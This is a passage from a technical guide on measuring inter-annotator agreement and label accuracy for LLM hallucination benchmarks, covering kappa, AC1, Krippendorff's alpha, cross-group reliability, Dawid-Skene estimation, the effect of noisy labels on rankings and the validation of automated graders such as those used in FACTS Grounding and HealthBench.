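Gwet also ran simulations with a prevalence of 95%. When both raters guessed 5% of the time, kappa underestimated their "true" reliability by 32% to 39%, while AC1 was off by less than 1%. But his simulated raters behaved as AC1 assumes, flipping a coin when unsure and otherwise labelling correctly, and he defined true reliability by the same model. The simulation therefore shows that AC1 works when its assumptions hold. Hallucination annotators are more likely to accept a sentence they are unsure about than to flip a coin, and two annotators who accept sentences by default will often agree without checking anything.

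Vach and Gerke (2023) object that AC1 has no fixed zero point. When two raters' labels are unrelated, kappa is 0, but AC1 can be positive or negative. The MDHJudgments annotators got an AC1 of 0.81, but two people who each flagged a random 10.1% of sections would get 0.78. Vach and Gerke conclude that AC1 is not a substitute for kappa and that researchers should not interpret it on kappa's scale.

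A low kappa can have more than one cause. In the example above, excellent annotators get a kappa of 0.14 when only 1% of responses are hallucinated. Alpha for MDHJudgments is about the same, but there the annotators missed most of the errors. A low kappa is therefore a reason for caution about the labels, but weak evidence about how good the annotators are. To judge the annotators, the builder needs responses with known answers.

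The warning also applies more to single labels than to a finished benchmark. At 5% prevalence, when both 95%-accurate annotators flag the same response, they are right 95% of the time. An adjudicator who reviews the responses they disagree on can recover most of the remaining hallucinations.

### Agreement on marked words

If annotators mark the false words in a response, the builder can compare the marked spans. The usual overlap score is the same formula as agreement on "error", applied to words:

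> overlap = 2 × words both marked / (words A marked + words B marked)

Suppose a response includes "Take 2,000 mg twice a day". One annotator marks "2,000 mg" and the other marks the whole sentence. The first span has two words, the second has six, and they share two, so the word-overlap score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 6) = 50%, although the annotators probably object to the same thing. Requiring an exact match would give them zero. It is fairer to report how often the annotators' spans overlap at all alongside the word-overlap score, and to tell annotators to mark the shortest phrase that makes the claim false.

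Adding up the words across all responses before dividing works better than averaging a score for each response, because the formula is undefined for a response in which neither annotator marks anything. To correct for chance, researchers can use the version of alpha that *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* introduced for stretches of continuous text.

### Comparing two groups

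A builder may also want to know whether doctors and fact-checkers label responses alike. Pooling everyone's labels and calculating alpha would mix disagreement between the groups with disagreement inside them. Wong and colleagues' cross-replication reliability, or xRR, uses only pairs with one label from each group:

> xRR = 1 − (observed disagreement between groups / disagreement expected by chance)

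The expected figure comes from comparing every label in one group with every label in the other, across all items. If each group gives one label per item, xRR equals Cohen's kappa.

The xRR was 0.18 between Cecil and Freedman's two kinds of adjudicator, 0.40 between GPT-5 and the fact-checkers, and about zero between first-pass annotators and either kind of adjudicator. The adjudicators saw mostly disputed sections, so low agreement with the first-pass annotators was likely, and the near-zero figure doesn't apply to the whole dataset.

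Cecil and Freedman say that xRR removes the effect of agreement within each group. Wong and colleagues' own analysis contradicts this. Annotators who can't agree with their colleagues can't agree consistently with outsiders either, so low agreement within the groups also holds down xRR. The correction requires a further step:

> normalised xRR = xRR / √(agreement within group 1 × agreement within group 2)

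If two groups each have an internal agreement of 0.4 and their xRR is also 0.4, the normalised value is 1. People in different groups then disagree no more than people in the same group.

Normalised xRR is unreliable when the values used to calculate it are uncertain. For the two kinds of adjudicator, alpha within the groups was 0.05 and about 0.15, so normalised xRR would be 0.18 / √(0.05 × 0.15), or about 2, but a number that should behave like a correlation cannot exceed 1. The two alphas came from small, separately chosen sets of sections, and the 95% interval for the doctors' alpha ran from −0.12 to 0.27. With estimates this uncertain, it is better to report xRR and the two alphas separately.

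### Drawing the doubly labelled sample

If the budget doesn't allow two annotators to label every response, the safest choice is to have a second annotator label a random sample of whole responses. The sample should include all the annotators' work and cover the full labelling period, because people may get faster and less careful over time. Annotators shouldn't know which responses someone else will also label. The builder must calculate agreement from the labels annotators gave before any discussion, since labels changed afterwards mostly reflect how persuasive the discussion was.

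When hallucinations are rare, a random sample contains too few to estimate an annotator's sensitivity precisely. If 5% of responses are hallucinated, a sample of 200 will contain about ten hallucinations, usually between four and 16, and a sample of 50 has an 8% chance of containing none. If the second annotator catches seven out of ten, the exact 95% interval for their sensitivity runs from 35% to 93%. GPT-5's 83% catch rate against the unanimous labels in MDHJudgments was based on six errors, and its interval ran from 43% to 100%.

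A builder can get more hallucinations into the sample by drawing extra responses that seem likely to contain one. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) checked GPT-4o's labels this way, using 180 question-answer pairs, half of which GPT-4o had labelled hallucinated, with equal numbers for each model and dataset. An expert who couldn't see GPT-4o's labels agreed with 91.1% of them. Kappa and AC1 were both 0.82, which Alansari and colleagues took to confirm that prevalence hadn't distorted the score.

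But kappa and AC1 are bound to be close when about half the labels are positive. The match comes from how they drew the sample and doesn't show what kappa would be at the natural prevalence. To estimate that, the builder must weight each part of the sample by its share of the full dataset. Suppose the 16 disagreements split evenly between the two halves, and GPT-4o had labelled only 10% of the full dataset hallucinated. The expert would confirm 91.1% of those labels and find hallucinations in 8.9% of the remaining responses. Raw agreement would stay at 91.1%, but kappa would fall to 0.62.

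Oversampling is still worth doing because it gives a more precise estimate of agreement on hallucinated responses. The builder must also include enough responses that seemed sound and record how likely each response was to be chosen.

### Confidence intervals for agreement

MDHJudgments has 13,217 pairs of labels, but they come from 1,741 sections in 464 responses. As with groups of related prompts, ignoring this makes the interval too narrow. A bootstrap that resamples whole responses avoids this:

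1. Draw responses at random from the sample, putting each one back, until there are as many as in the original. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include every section and every label from each response drawn.
3. Recalculate the agreement measure.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Cecil and Freedman resampled responses 10,000 times for their precision and recall figures. For the agreement figures they resampled sections, also 10,000 times, because they had chosen sections individually for double adjudication. When they tried both methods on the recall figures, the interval limits differed by no more than three percentage points, and resampling sections gave narrower intervals. The difference could be larger in a benchmark with longer or fewer responses. Ready-made software may resample single items by default,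 so a builder should check this before using its intervals.

Even a careful bootstrap usually accounts only for the choice of responses. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the standard variance formulas ignore the choice of annotators. If three pharmacists labelled the sample, the interval describes how much those three would agree on similar responses, but another three might agree much more or much less. A simple check is to leave out one annotator at a time and recalculate alpha. If alpha rises from 0.3 to 0.6 without one person, the builder should look at how that person applied the guideline.

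### What to report together

Favourable agreement figures can be hard to interpret, as *MedHal* (2025) shows. Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues had two PhD students check whether the labels on 400 medical statements were valid. *MedHal* reports raw agreement of 86% and an AC1 of 0.83, and describes this as high agreement. But one student accepted 86.3% of the labels and the other 96.3%. Together with the raw agreement, these rates imply a Cohen's kappa of about 0.15. They also imply that one student rejected about 55 labels and the other about 15, and that both rejected only about seven of the same labels.

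*PerHalluEval* (Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reports AC1 as the only agreement statistic for its Persian benchmark, with values of 0.89 for question answering and 0.91 for summaries. At least two of three annotators confirmed a hallucination in over 95% of the items, but annotators who marked a random 95% of items as hallucinated would also have an AC1 of about 0.9. Readers can rule out random marking only because the paper also gives the number of rejected items. At least two annotators rejected 171 of the 4,000 question-answering items, compared with about 29 expected by chance.

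A benchmark's documentation should therefore include:

- the number of pairs in which both annotators flagged the item, neither did, or only one did, with the splits broken down by annotator
- raw agreement, and agreement on "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated" separately
- Krippendorff's alpha with a 95% interval, and the unit that the builder resampled
- the number of responses, items and annotators, and how the builder chose the doubly labelled sample
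- the share of items that each annotator flagged.

AC1 is a reasonable addition for comparison with other work, but it shouldn't replace alpha. If there is room for only one line, the pair counts are the most useful, because a reader can calculate nearly everything else from them. Publishing an anonymous annotator code with each label lets other researchers check whether one person caused most of the disagreement.

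## How much agreement is enough

Researchers usually judge an agreement figure by comparing it with a published cut-off. The common cut-offs rest on little evidence, and nobody designed them for hallucination labels. A benchmark builder can learn more by working out how many wrong labels the figure implies and whether that many errors would change the benchmark's results.

### Where the usual cut-offs come from

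Richard Landis and Gary Koch published the best-known scale for interpreting kappa in 1977. CBU statistics Wiki's *Benchmarks for kappa (Landis & Koch, 1977)* lists its bands, which run from "slight" (0.01–0.20) through "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" to "almost perfect" (0.81–1.00). Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". They wanted consistent words for discussing an example in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and they gave no evidence that labels become trustworthy at 0.61 or 0.81.

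Hallucination researchers still use Landis and Koch's labels. *Halluscoring 2026* describes kappas of 0.94 and above as "almost perfect", Agarwal and colleagues say the same of 0.83, and *Hallucination-Free?* calls 0.77 "substantial". The TRIVIA+ paper describes its 0.46 as "fair-to-good", a phrase from Joseph Fleiss's scale. On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.46 is "moderate".

Krippendorff's limits are stricter. In his textbook *Content Analysis*, he advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. He and his colleagues adopted these limits in the 1960s for a study of violence on television. He justified them partly with an experiment in which American coders rated television characters on scales that used Dutch words they didn't understand. The coders still agreed well above chance, so moderate agreement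 did not guarantee that the data meant anything. Krippendorff also wrote that the limit should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be.

Artstein and Poesio found in their own work that labels were of reasonable quality only when agreement was above 0.8. But they doubted that one cut-off could suit every purpose, because other researchers had built useful datasets with agreement of about 0.7. They also thought that publication shouldn't depend on reaching a minimum level of agreement.

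Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, objected that an agreement cut-off ignores the pattern of disagreement. In their simulations, machine-learning programs performed well despite random labelling mistakes, even when agreement was low. When annotators had a systematic habit, such as overusing one label, the programs learned the habit along with the task. This could happen even when agreement was above the usual cut-off of 0.80.

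### What other projects have reported

Published agreement values from similar tasks are a more practical comparison. The table includes *ClinHallu* (2026), a medical benchmark for which two evaluators with medical backgrounds labelled a 10% sample.

| Source | Measure | Agreement | What annotators judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Halluscoring 2026*, HalluScore data | Cohen's kappa | 0.94–0.98 | Brief answers, with a gold answer and evidence supplied |
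| *Halluscoring 2026*, HalluTruthQA data | Cohen's kappa | 0.92 | Whole answers, with a gold answer supplied |
| *ClinHallu* | Cohen's kappa | 0.92 | Whether the answer was correct |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | Whole answers, with a short gold answer and outside sources if needed |
| *Hallucination-Free?* | Cohen's kappa | 0.77 | Legal research answers: correct, incomplete or hallucinated |
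| *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* | Fleiss' kappa | 0.46 | Answers based on documents, some of them very long |
| Cecil and Freedman | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 | Sections of medical responses, with no gold answer |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 and 0.91 | Answers and summaries that models wrote to be false |
| Lamarche and colleagues | Gwet's AC1 | 0.83 | Whether existing labels on medical statements were valid |

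The last two rows aren't comparable with the rest, because AC1 stays high when nearly all labels are the same.

Among the other rows, agreement seems to depend most on how much help annotators received. HalluScore's annotators could compare a brief answer with a verified one, so they rarely had to establish a fact themselves. Annotators of MDHJudgments, Cecil and Freedman's dataset, had no such help. Their alpha was 0.79 when they judged whether a section contained a claim at all, so they weren't careless about everything. Agreement fell sharply only when they had to decide whether the section was wrong.

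Finer distinctions also lower agreement. In HalluTruthQA, kappa was 0.92 for whether a response was hallucinated, 0.86 for broad types of hallucination and 0.80 for detailed types. In ClinHallu, it was 0.92 for the answer and between 0.82 and 0.86 for errors at particular stages of a model's reasoning. A kappa of 0.80 for a detailed classification may therefore reflect more careful work than 0.85 for a yes-or-no label.

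The legal study's agreement figure is high for such a difficult task. A fourth labeller, who knew the process only from the written criteria, labelled 48 responses without seeing the original labels or talking to the original labellers. This is a good test of whether a newcomer can apply the guideline. But 85.4% agreement on 48 responses has an exact 95% interval of about 72% to 94%, which puts kappa anywhere from roughly 0.6 to 0.9. Valjakka and colleagues' 300 doubly labelled answers gave a narrower interval for kappa, from 0.73 to 0.88. When the legal team later rechecked every hallucination label, one product's accuracy changed only from 19% to 20%.

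It also matters what an agreement figure compares. Agarwal and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.83 between their medical experts' labels and the hallucination types a model had been told to produce. This helps show whether the model followed its instructions, but it doesn't measure how well the experts agreed with each other.

### The figures that nobody publishes

Published agreement figures are probably higher than typical agreement. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination from language-processing conferences and journals between 2019 and 2024. Agreement was high in 20 of them, medium in 15 and low in two, by commonly used thresholds. The other 27 reported no figure.

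Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that researchers with poor agreement may have left it out, partly because reviewers might reject their papers. Eight of the 27 may have had no agreement figure to report, since one used a single annotator and seven didn't give the number of annotators. If the other 19 all had low agreement, the share of low results would be 38% (21 out of 56), compared with 5% (2 out of 37) among published figures. The real share is probably between the two.

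The survey is also a weak guide to specialised benchmarks. Nearly half of the evaluations (31) concerned summaries, and only 16 required annotators with expertise in a field, such as computer science or linguistics. A kappa of 0.5 among pharmacists judging long responses is therefore not necessarily low for that kind of work.

### From agreement to accuracy

Under simple assumptions, kappa shows how often annotators are wrong. Suppose half the responses are hallucinated, and two annotators are each right with probability a, on both kinds of response. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Chance agreement is one half, so:

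> raw agreement = a² + (1 − a)²
>
> kappa = (raw agreement − 1/2) / (1/2) = (2a − 1)²

Solving for *a* gives each annotator's error rate. The next table lists this rate for Krippendorff's two limits and for the lower end of each Landis and Koch band.

| Kappa | Where the value comes from | Each annotator's error rate | Wrong labels when both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Bottom of "almost perfect" | 5% | 0.3% |
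| 0.80 | Krippendorff's main limit | 5% | 0.3% |
| 0.667 | Krippendorff's lower limit | 9% | 1% |
| 0.61 | Bottom of "substantial" | 11% | 1.5% |
| 0.41 | Bottom of "moderate" | 18% | 5% |
| 0.21 | Bottom of "fair" | 27% | 12% |

Even "almost perfect" agreement can therefore mean that one label in 20 is wrong. The last column shows why double labelling is worth the money. Two annotators with a kappa of only 0.61 would rarely agree on a wrong label, so an adjudicator who settled their disagreements correctly would leave very few wrong labels in the set.

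Kappa can also be 0.80 when annotators make only one kind of mistake. Suppose half the responses are hallucinated, and each annotator misses 11% of the hallucinations but never flags a sound response. The overall error rate is still between 5% and 6%, but every mistake makes the models look better than they are.

A more general formula covers any prevalence P and any two annotators who have the same sensitivity and specificity, where q is the share of items each one flags:

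> kappa = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² × P(1 − P) / (q(1 − q))

This helps to explain the alpha of 0.15 in MDHJudgments. Doctors found errors in about 40% of the sections in the main analysis, and a typical first-pass annotator caught only 21% of the errors in the final labels. With those figures and the few false alarms, the formula gives an alpha of about 0.1. If the doctors' verdicts are broadly right, missed errors can therefore account for the low agreement without errors also being rare.

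### When annotators make the same mistakes

All these calculations assume that the annotators' mistakes are independent. Suppose 500 of 1,000 responses are hallucinated, and 100 of those hallucinations are so subtle that both annotators miss them. On the other 900 responses, each annotator makes independent mistakes 2% of the time. They disagree on only about 35 responses, and their kappa is 0.93.

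Each annotator is wrong on 118 of the 1,000 responses, or 11.8%, and catches only 78% of the hallucinations. The simple formula underestimates this error rate, giving about 2% for a kappa of 0.93.

Annotators can make the same mistakes because they trained together, used the same reference book or tend to accept fluent text. If they are given a wrong gold answer, both will probably mark a correct response as hallucinated, and this will count as agreement. HalluScore's very high kappas are good evidence that annotators applied the gold answers consistently, but almost no evidence of whether those answers were correct.

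High agreement also doesn't show that annotators are using the right definition of a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues point out that when annotators judge whether answers are faithful to a reference, their agreement doesn't show that their labels measure factual correctness. If two annotators both reject every true claim that is missing from the reference, they will agree perfectly on those claims, but their labels will be wrong for a benchmark about truth.

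### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each annotator's accuracy when nobody knows the true labels. For a yes-or-no label, it gives each annotator their own sensitivity and specificity, and works as follows:

1. Use the majority label for each response as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses to estimate their sensitivity and specificity, and estimate the prevalence.
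3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each response is hallucinated.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

Step 3 starts with the odds that any given response is hallucinated, P / (1 − P). Each annotator's flag multiplies these odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and each pass multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

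Suppose the prevalence is 10%. A careful annotator has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, while two hasty ones have a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 98%. The careful annotator flags a response and the other two pass it:

> odds = (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.01) × (0.7 / 0.98)² ≈ 5.1

The probability that the response is hallucinated is 5.1 / 6.1, or about 84%, although a majority vote would have passed it. The two passes are weak evidence that the response is accurate, because hasty annotators miss most hallucinations.

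The method assumes that annotators make independent mistakes once the true label is fixed, and that each annotator is equally accurate on easy and hard responses. It also needs annotators who are mostly better than chance, and normally at least three of them. Two annotators' labels provide only three independent frequencies, which isn't enough to estimate the five unknowns (the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities). With three annotators, there are seven frequencies and seven unknowns.

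Hallucination labels often break the first two assumptions, because annotators all find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. With three such annotators in the example with 100 subtle hallucinations, the method would estimate a prevalence of about 40% and a sensitivity of about 98%, when the true figures are 50% and 78%.

TRIVIA+ used the method to choose annotators. After annotators had labelled the first third of the data, it removed several whom the method had rated poorly, and three of those remaining labelled each later response. This is a sensible way to remove people who click at random. But if most annotators overlook subtle errors, the one who finds them will seem to raise false alarms, and the builder could remove the best annotator. Before removing anyone, it is safer to have an adjudicator read a sample of that person's disputed labels or to test the person on responses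 with known answers.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* also reports figures that hint at shared mistakes or changing accuracy. With independent mistakes and 35% of responses hallucinated, the annotators' individual accuracy of 77% would give a kappa of about 0.27, well below the 0.46 the team measured. Removing weak annotators probably explains some of the difference. The comparison is rough because annotators chose among four labels for each sentence, while the formula assumes two.

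### What label errors do to a hallucination rate

A labelled set gives an observed hallucination rate, which includes correct flags and false alarms:

> observed rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

If 5% of responses are hallucinated and annotators are right 95% of the time on both kinds, the observed rate is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%. The benchmark nearly doubles the model's error rate, even though these annotators would have a kappa of 0.81 on a balanced set. Annotators who miss most errors have the opposite effect:

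| True rate | Observed, if annotators are 95% right on both kinds | Observed, if annotators catch 21% of errors and wrongly flag 2% of sound items |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 23.0% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 11.5% |

A builder who knows the sensitivity and specificity can reverse the calculation:

> corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

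For the first example, this gives (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

When hallucinations are rare, the corrected hallucination rate depends heavily on specificity. If the builder assumes a specificity of 95% but it is really 93%, the observed rate will be 11.4% and the corrected rate 7.1%. If specificity is really 97%, the corrected rate will be 2.9%. Estimating specificity to within two percentage points takes about 456 responses known to be sound.

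The correction also widens the confidence interval. With 1,000 labelled responses and those 456 sound ones, the corrected rate would be 5% plus or minus about 2.9 points. Having an adjudicator check every flagged response would remove most of the uncertainty about false alarms and is usually a better use of expert time than a statistical correction. The builder would still have to estimate how many hallucinations nobody flagged.

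### Gaps between models

If annotators make errors at the same rates on every model's responses, false alarms affect all the models similarly and the gaps between them shrink:

> observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A true gap of 5 points between two models shrinks to 4.5 when annotators are 95% accurate and to 2.7 when they are 77% accurate. The order of the models stays the same on average, but the builder needs more data to detect it. With perfect labels, the earlier comparison of 20% and 15% error rates needed about 900 prompts per model. It would need about 1,270 with 95% accurate labels and 4,700 with 77% accurate ones.

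Label errors that differ between models are more dangerous, because they can widen a gap or reverse it. Valjakka and colleagues' published counts show this for an automated grader, GPT-5-mini, under their factual-correctness prompt. It wrongly flagged 11 of the 186 Gemma answers that the human annotator had passed (6%), but 32 of the 147 such Mistral answers (22%). Mistral's hallucination rate was 13 points above Gemma's according to the human labels, and 19 points above according to the grader's. Human annotators could make the same kind of error if one model writes longer answers or sounds more confident. Neither kappa nor the correction formula will fix this if the builder pools all the models' responses.

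### How noisy labels changed TRIVIA+'s results

People who test hallucination detectors usually treat the labels as the truth, so any labelling mistake can count against the detector. If 5% of responses contain hallucinations and the labels are 95% accurate, half of the responses labelled as hallucinations would actually be sound. A perfect detector would then appear to catch only half of the hallucinations.

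TRIVIA+ tested the effect by replacing its final labels with worse ones. One set came from a language model whose labels were right only 74.9% of the time. Three other sets had errors in 15% of the labels. The first used dissenting labels from randomly chosen annotators, the second used dissenting labels chosen at random from all annotators, and the third flipped labels at random. The scores below are F1, which combines precision with the share of hallucinations caught and has a maximum of 1.

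| Labels used for scoring | SelfCheckGPT with Claude | Language model judge | Judge with three examples | Fine-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.663 |
| A language model's labels | 0.763 | – | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| Chosen annotators' dissenting labels | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 |
| Random dissenting labels | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.620 |

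The 0.929 is the most misleading result. The judge with three examples used almost the same prompt as the model that produced the labels, so it tended to make the same mistakes, and these were scored as correct. Its accuracy was 93.0% against the model's labels but only 73.8% against the human labels. Anyone who saw only the 93.0% would think the detector was nearly ready for use.

Randomly flipping labels lowered every detector's score and brought the scores closer together. The gap between the best and worst of these four shrank from 0.031 to 0.011, and the fine-tuned Mistral model moved from last place to first. Those differences are too small to prove a real change in ranking, but they show that rankings are unreliable when labels are this noisy. Real annotators' mistakes distorted the results less than random flips did, perhaps because people and detectors struggled with the same responses.

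Noise in the training labels mattered less. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, while the judge with examples hardly changed. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* says in its introduction that realistic errors, in contrast to random ones, hinder detection significantly. The results don't support that contrast, because the fine-tuned model had its lowest F1 after training on randomly flipped labels, and the paper's discussion reports no significant difference.

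All of these scores are calculated as if the final human labels were correct. Those labels came from majority votes among annotators who found the task hard, so they contain errors too, and the detectors' true performance is uncertain.

### Requirements for different uses

Labels that are good enough for one purpose may be useless for another. A kappa of 0.80 is a reasonable target when annotators grade short answers against a supplied gold answer, and a lower figure is often a sign of a faulty guideline. For long expert responses, sensitivity and specificity are much more informative than kappa.

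Ranking models requires the least label accuracy, as long as annotators make errors at similar rates on every model. To check this, the builder should have two people label a sample of each model's responses and compare the annotators' error rates between models. HalluScore does part of this by reporting kappa separately for all 17 models. If the annotators' specificity could differ by two points between two models, a two-point gap in the models' hallucination rates may come entirely from the labels, so the builder should treat the models as tied.

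To estimate a hallucination rate, the builder needs a random sample of responses and good estimates of how often annotators miss hallucinations and how often they flag correct responses. Specificity matters more when the expected rate is low. A project that expects a rate near 50% can use annotators who are 95% accurate, but one that expects 1% needs an adjudicator to check their labels, because about five in every six flags would be false alarms.

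Labels for testing detectors have to be more accurate than the detectors. If the labels are 90% right, they can't reliably distinguish a detector with 94% accuracy from one with 96%. The labels should also come from people who haven't seen the output of any detector being tested. When that isn't possible, the builder should report scores separately for the labels that a detector influenced.

The most demanding use is certifying that a harmful error, such as a tenfold overdose, is rare. If reviewers catch every such error and find none in n randomly chosen, independent responses, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 / n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 responses. If reviewers catch only half the errors, it takes about 6,000, and at the 21% sensitivity of MDHJudgments' annotators, more than 14,000.

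The builder has to measure the reviewers' sensitivity by planting realistic errors of the same kind. If reviewers catch 45 of 50, the lower 95% limit on their sensitivity is 78%, and a cautious builder would use that limit and check about 3,850 responses. Agreement can't measure sensitivity here, because two reviewers who find no errors agree on every response whether or not they read carefully, and their kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero).

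## Checking automated graders and keeping the benchmark current

Existing expert labels can't be used to score a new model, because nobody has labelled that model's responses. HalluScore came with human labels for more than 14,000 responses, but Alansari and colleagues needed new responses when they used its questions to study the internal states of six models. They had GPT-4o label these responses. They rejected BLEURT, an older program that scores how closely a response resembles the gold answer, because it handles Arabic badly and can mark a correct paraphrase wrong.

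Most benchmarks that rank new models therefore depend on an automated grader. The builder should treat the grader as another annotator whose accuracy is unknown, and test it before publishing any scores.

### Testing a grader against experts

To test an automated grader, the builder compares its labels with experts' labels on a random sample of responses. The sample should exclude any response used in writing the grader's prompt. It should include responses from every field the benchmark covers and from the models the benchmark will rank. The builder should measure false alarms and misses separately, because a grader can have high accuracy and still miss most hallucinations.

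This nearly happened with FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a long response sticks to a supplied document. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate graders with human ratings of 320 held-out responses. The raters had passed 252 responses (78.8%) and failed 68. The published percentages imply these counts for five of the candidates:

| Grader | Prompt | Accuracy | Bad responses caught (of 68) | Good responses wrongly flagged (of 252) |
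|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Old | 80.9% | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Old | 80.0% | 23 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | Old | 79.1% | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | 75.9% | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | New | 71.6% | 46 | 69 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate candidate, but it caught only 10 of the 68 bad responses. A program that passed every response would have been 78.8% accurate. Graders can also be very sensitive to their prompts. Between GPT-5's two rows, a slight change to the prompt more than doubled the number of bad responses it caught and nearly quadrupled its false alarms.

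Cheng and colleagues chose their graders by macro F1 instead of accuracy. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, so both count equally even if one is rare.

A program that passed everything would have a macro F1 of 44%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each with the new prompt, had the highest scores, at 65.3% and 65.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt had 64.9%, but the gap is too small to mean much on 320 responses. Picking the best of 13 combinations on the same responses also makes the winners look slightly better than they are. Testing them on a second held-out sample would give a fairer figure.

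The FACTS team validated two graders for questions about images. One checks whether a response includes the essential facts (coverage) and had a macro F1 of 72.3. The other checks for contradictions and had a macro F1 of 78.2. It caught 78.3% of the contradictions that people had marked but also flagged 17.7% of the items without one, so only 63.4% of its flags were correct.

The coverage grader was too strict in validation, passing only 64.2% of the responses that people judged to have enough coverage. At that rate, it would pass at most 64.2% of any model's responses, even if all of them were adequate. On the leaderboard, however, it passed 67.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses and 68.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's. The validation sample may have been small or unrepresentative, or the grader may be more lenient with Gemini's responses. Separate validation figures for each model would help show which.

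### How a grader can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A hallucinates in 200 of 1,000 responses and model B in 160 of 1,000. The grader comes from model A's developer and makes some of the same factual errors as A, so it misses more of A's hallucinations than B's. Model B tends to add background detail, which the grader sometimes flags even when it is true.

| | Model A | Model B | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
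| Hallucinations caught | 140 of 200 (70%) | 144 of 160 (90%) | 284 of 360 (79%) |
| Sound responses wrongly flagged | 16 of 800 (2%) | 50 of 840 (6%) | 66 of 1,640 (4%) |
| True hallucination rate | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| Rate according to the grader | 15.6% | 19.4% | 17.5% |

Model B looks nearly four points worse, although it is actually four points better. A builder who checked only the pooled results would see 93% accuracy, a kappa of 0.76 and an overall rate within half a point of the truth.

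Checking the grader separately on each model exposes the problem and lets the builder correct each model's hallucination rate using the grader's error rates for that model. But estimating a 70% catch rate to within 10 percentage points requires about 80 labelled hallucinations, which means labelling about 400 random responses if the model hallucinates 20% of the time. On a long leaderboard, it makes sense to start with the models near the top and those that share a developer with the grader.

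Using graders from different companies also helps. FACTS Grounding averages verdicts from a Google model and an OpenAI model, because models tend to score their own outputs higher. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, also gives a model's rank under a second grader whenever the main grader comes from the same developer as the model. But both graders may give long answers lower scores, and averaging won't remove that bias.

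A grader may also do well on one kind of text and badly on another. Huang and colleagues tested graders that search the medical literature before judging a claim. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, this method caught 81% of the false claims in SciFact, a set of expert-written scientific claims, but 22 of the 86 errors (26%) that clinicians had confirmed in MedExpert's long answers. In both tests, about 57% of its flags were correct, so checking only for false alarms would have missed the difference.

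### HealthBench and its physicians

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets it. The criteria cover completeness and communication as well as accuracy, so a HealthBench score isn't a hallucination rate. However, its grader has been compared with experts on an unusually large scale.

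*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes a HealthBench dataset of 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether responses met one of 34 general criteria. Two to five physicians judged each of 29,511 cases and disagreed on 22.5%. GPT-4.1's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on a random 3,000 of these examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians against one another.

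GPT-4.1 therefore matched individual physicians about as well as they matched each other. This is useful evidence, but physicians disagree so often that matching them is a modest standard. The comparison covers only the 34 general criteria, while most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* used the grader on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. Repeating the check on HealthBench's own examples confirmed the published figure, but didn't test the grader on AI Overviews.

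Borgohain and Mariathas found that removing the votes of seven outlier physicians changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing them wouldn't have helped much. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer prompts could therefore help, but only a little, because these two problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

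Agreement between physicians can also be too low a standard for a grader. *JHealthBench-L* compares nine candidate graders with adjudicated labels and uses the physicians' agreement with each other, 75.6%, as a reference line. If two physicians make independent mistakes at the same rate, 75.6% agreement means that each is right about 86% of the time. If the adjudicated labels are correct, a grader that matches 76% of them would reach the line but be wrong 24% of the time, compared with about 14% for each physician. For a fair comparison, the builder should score both the grader and a physician against labels that neither of them influenced.

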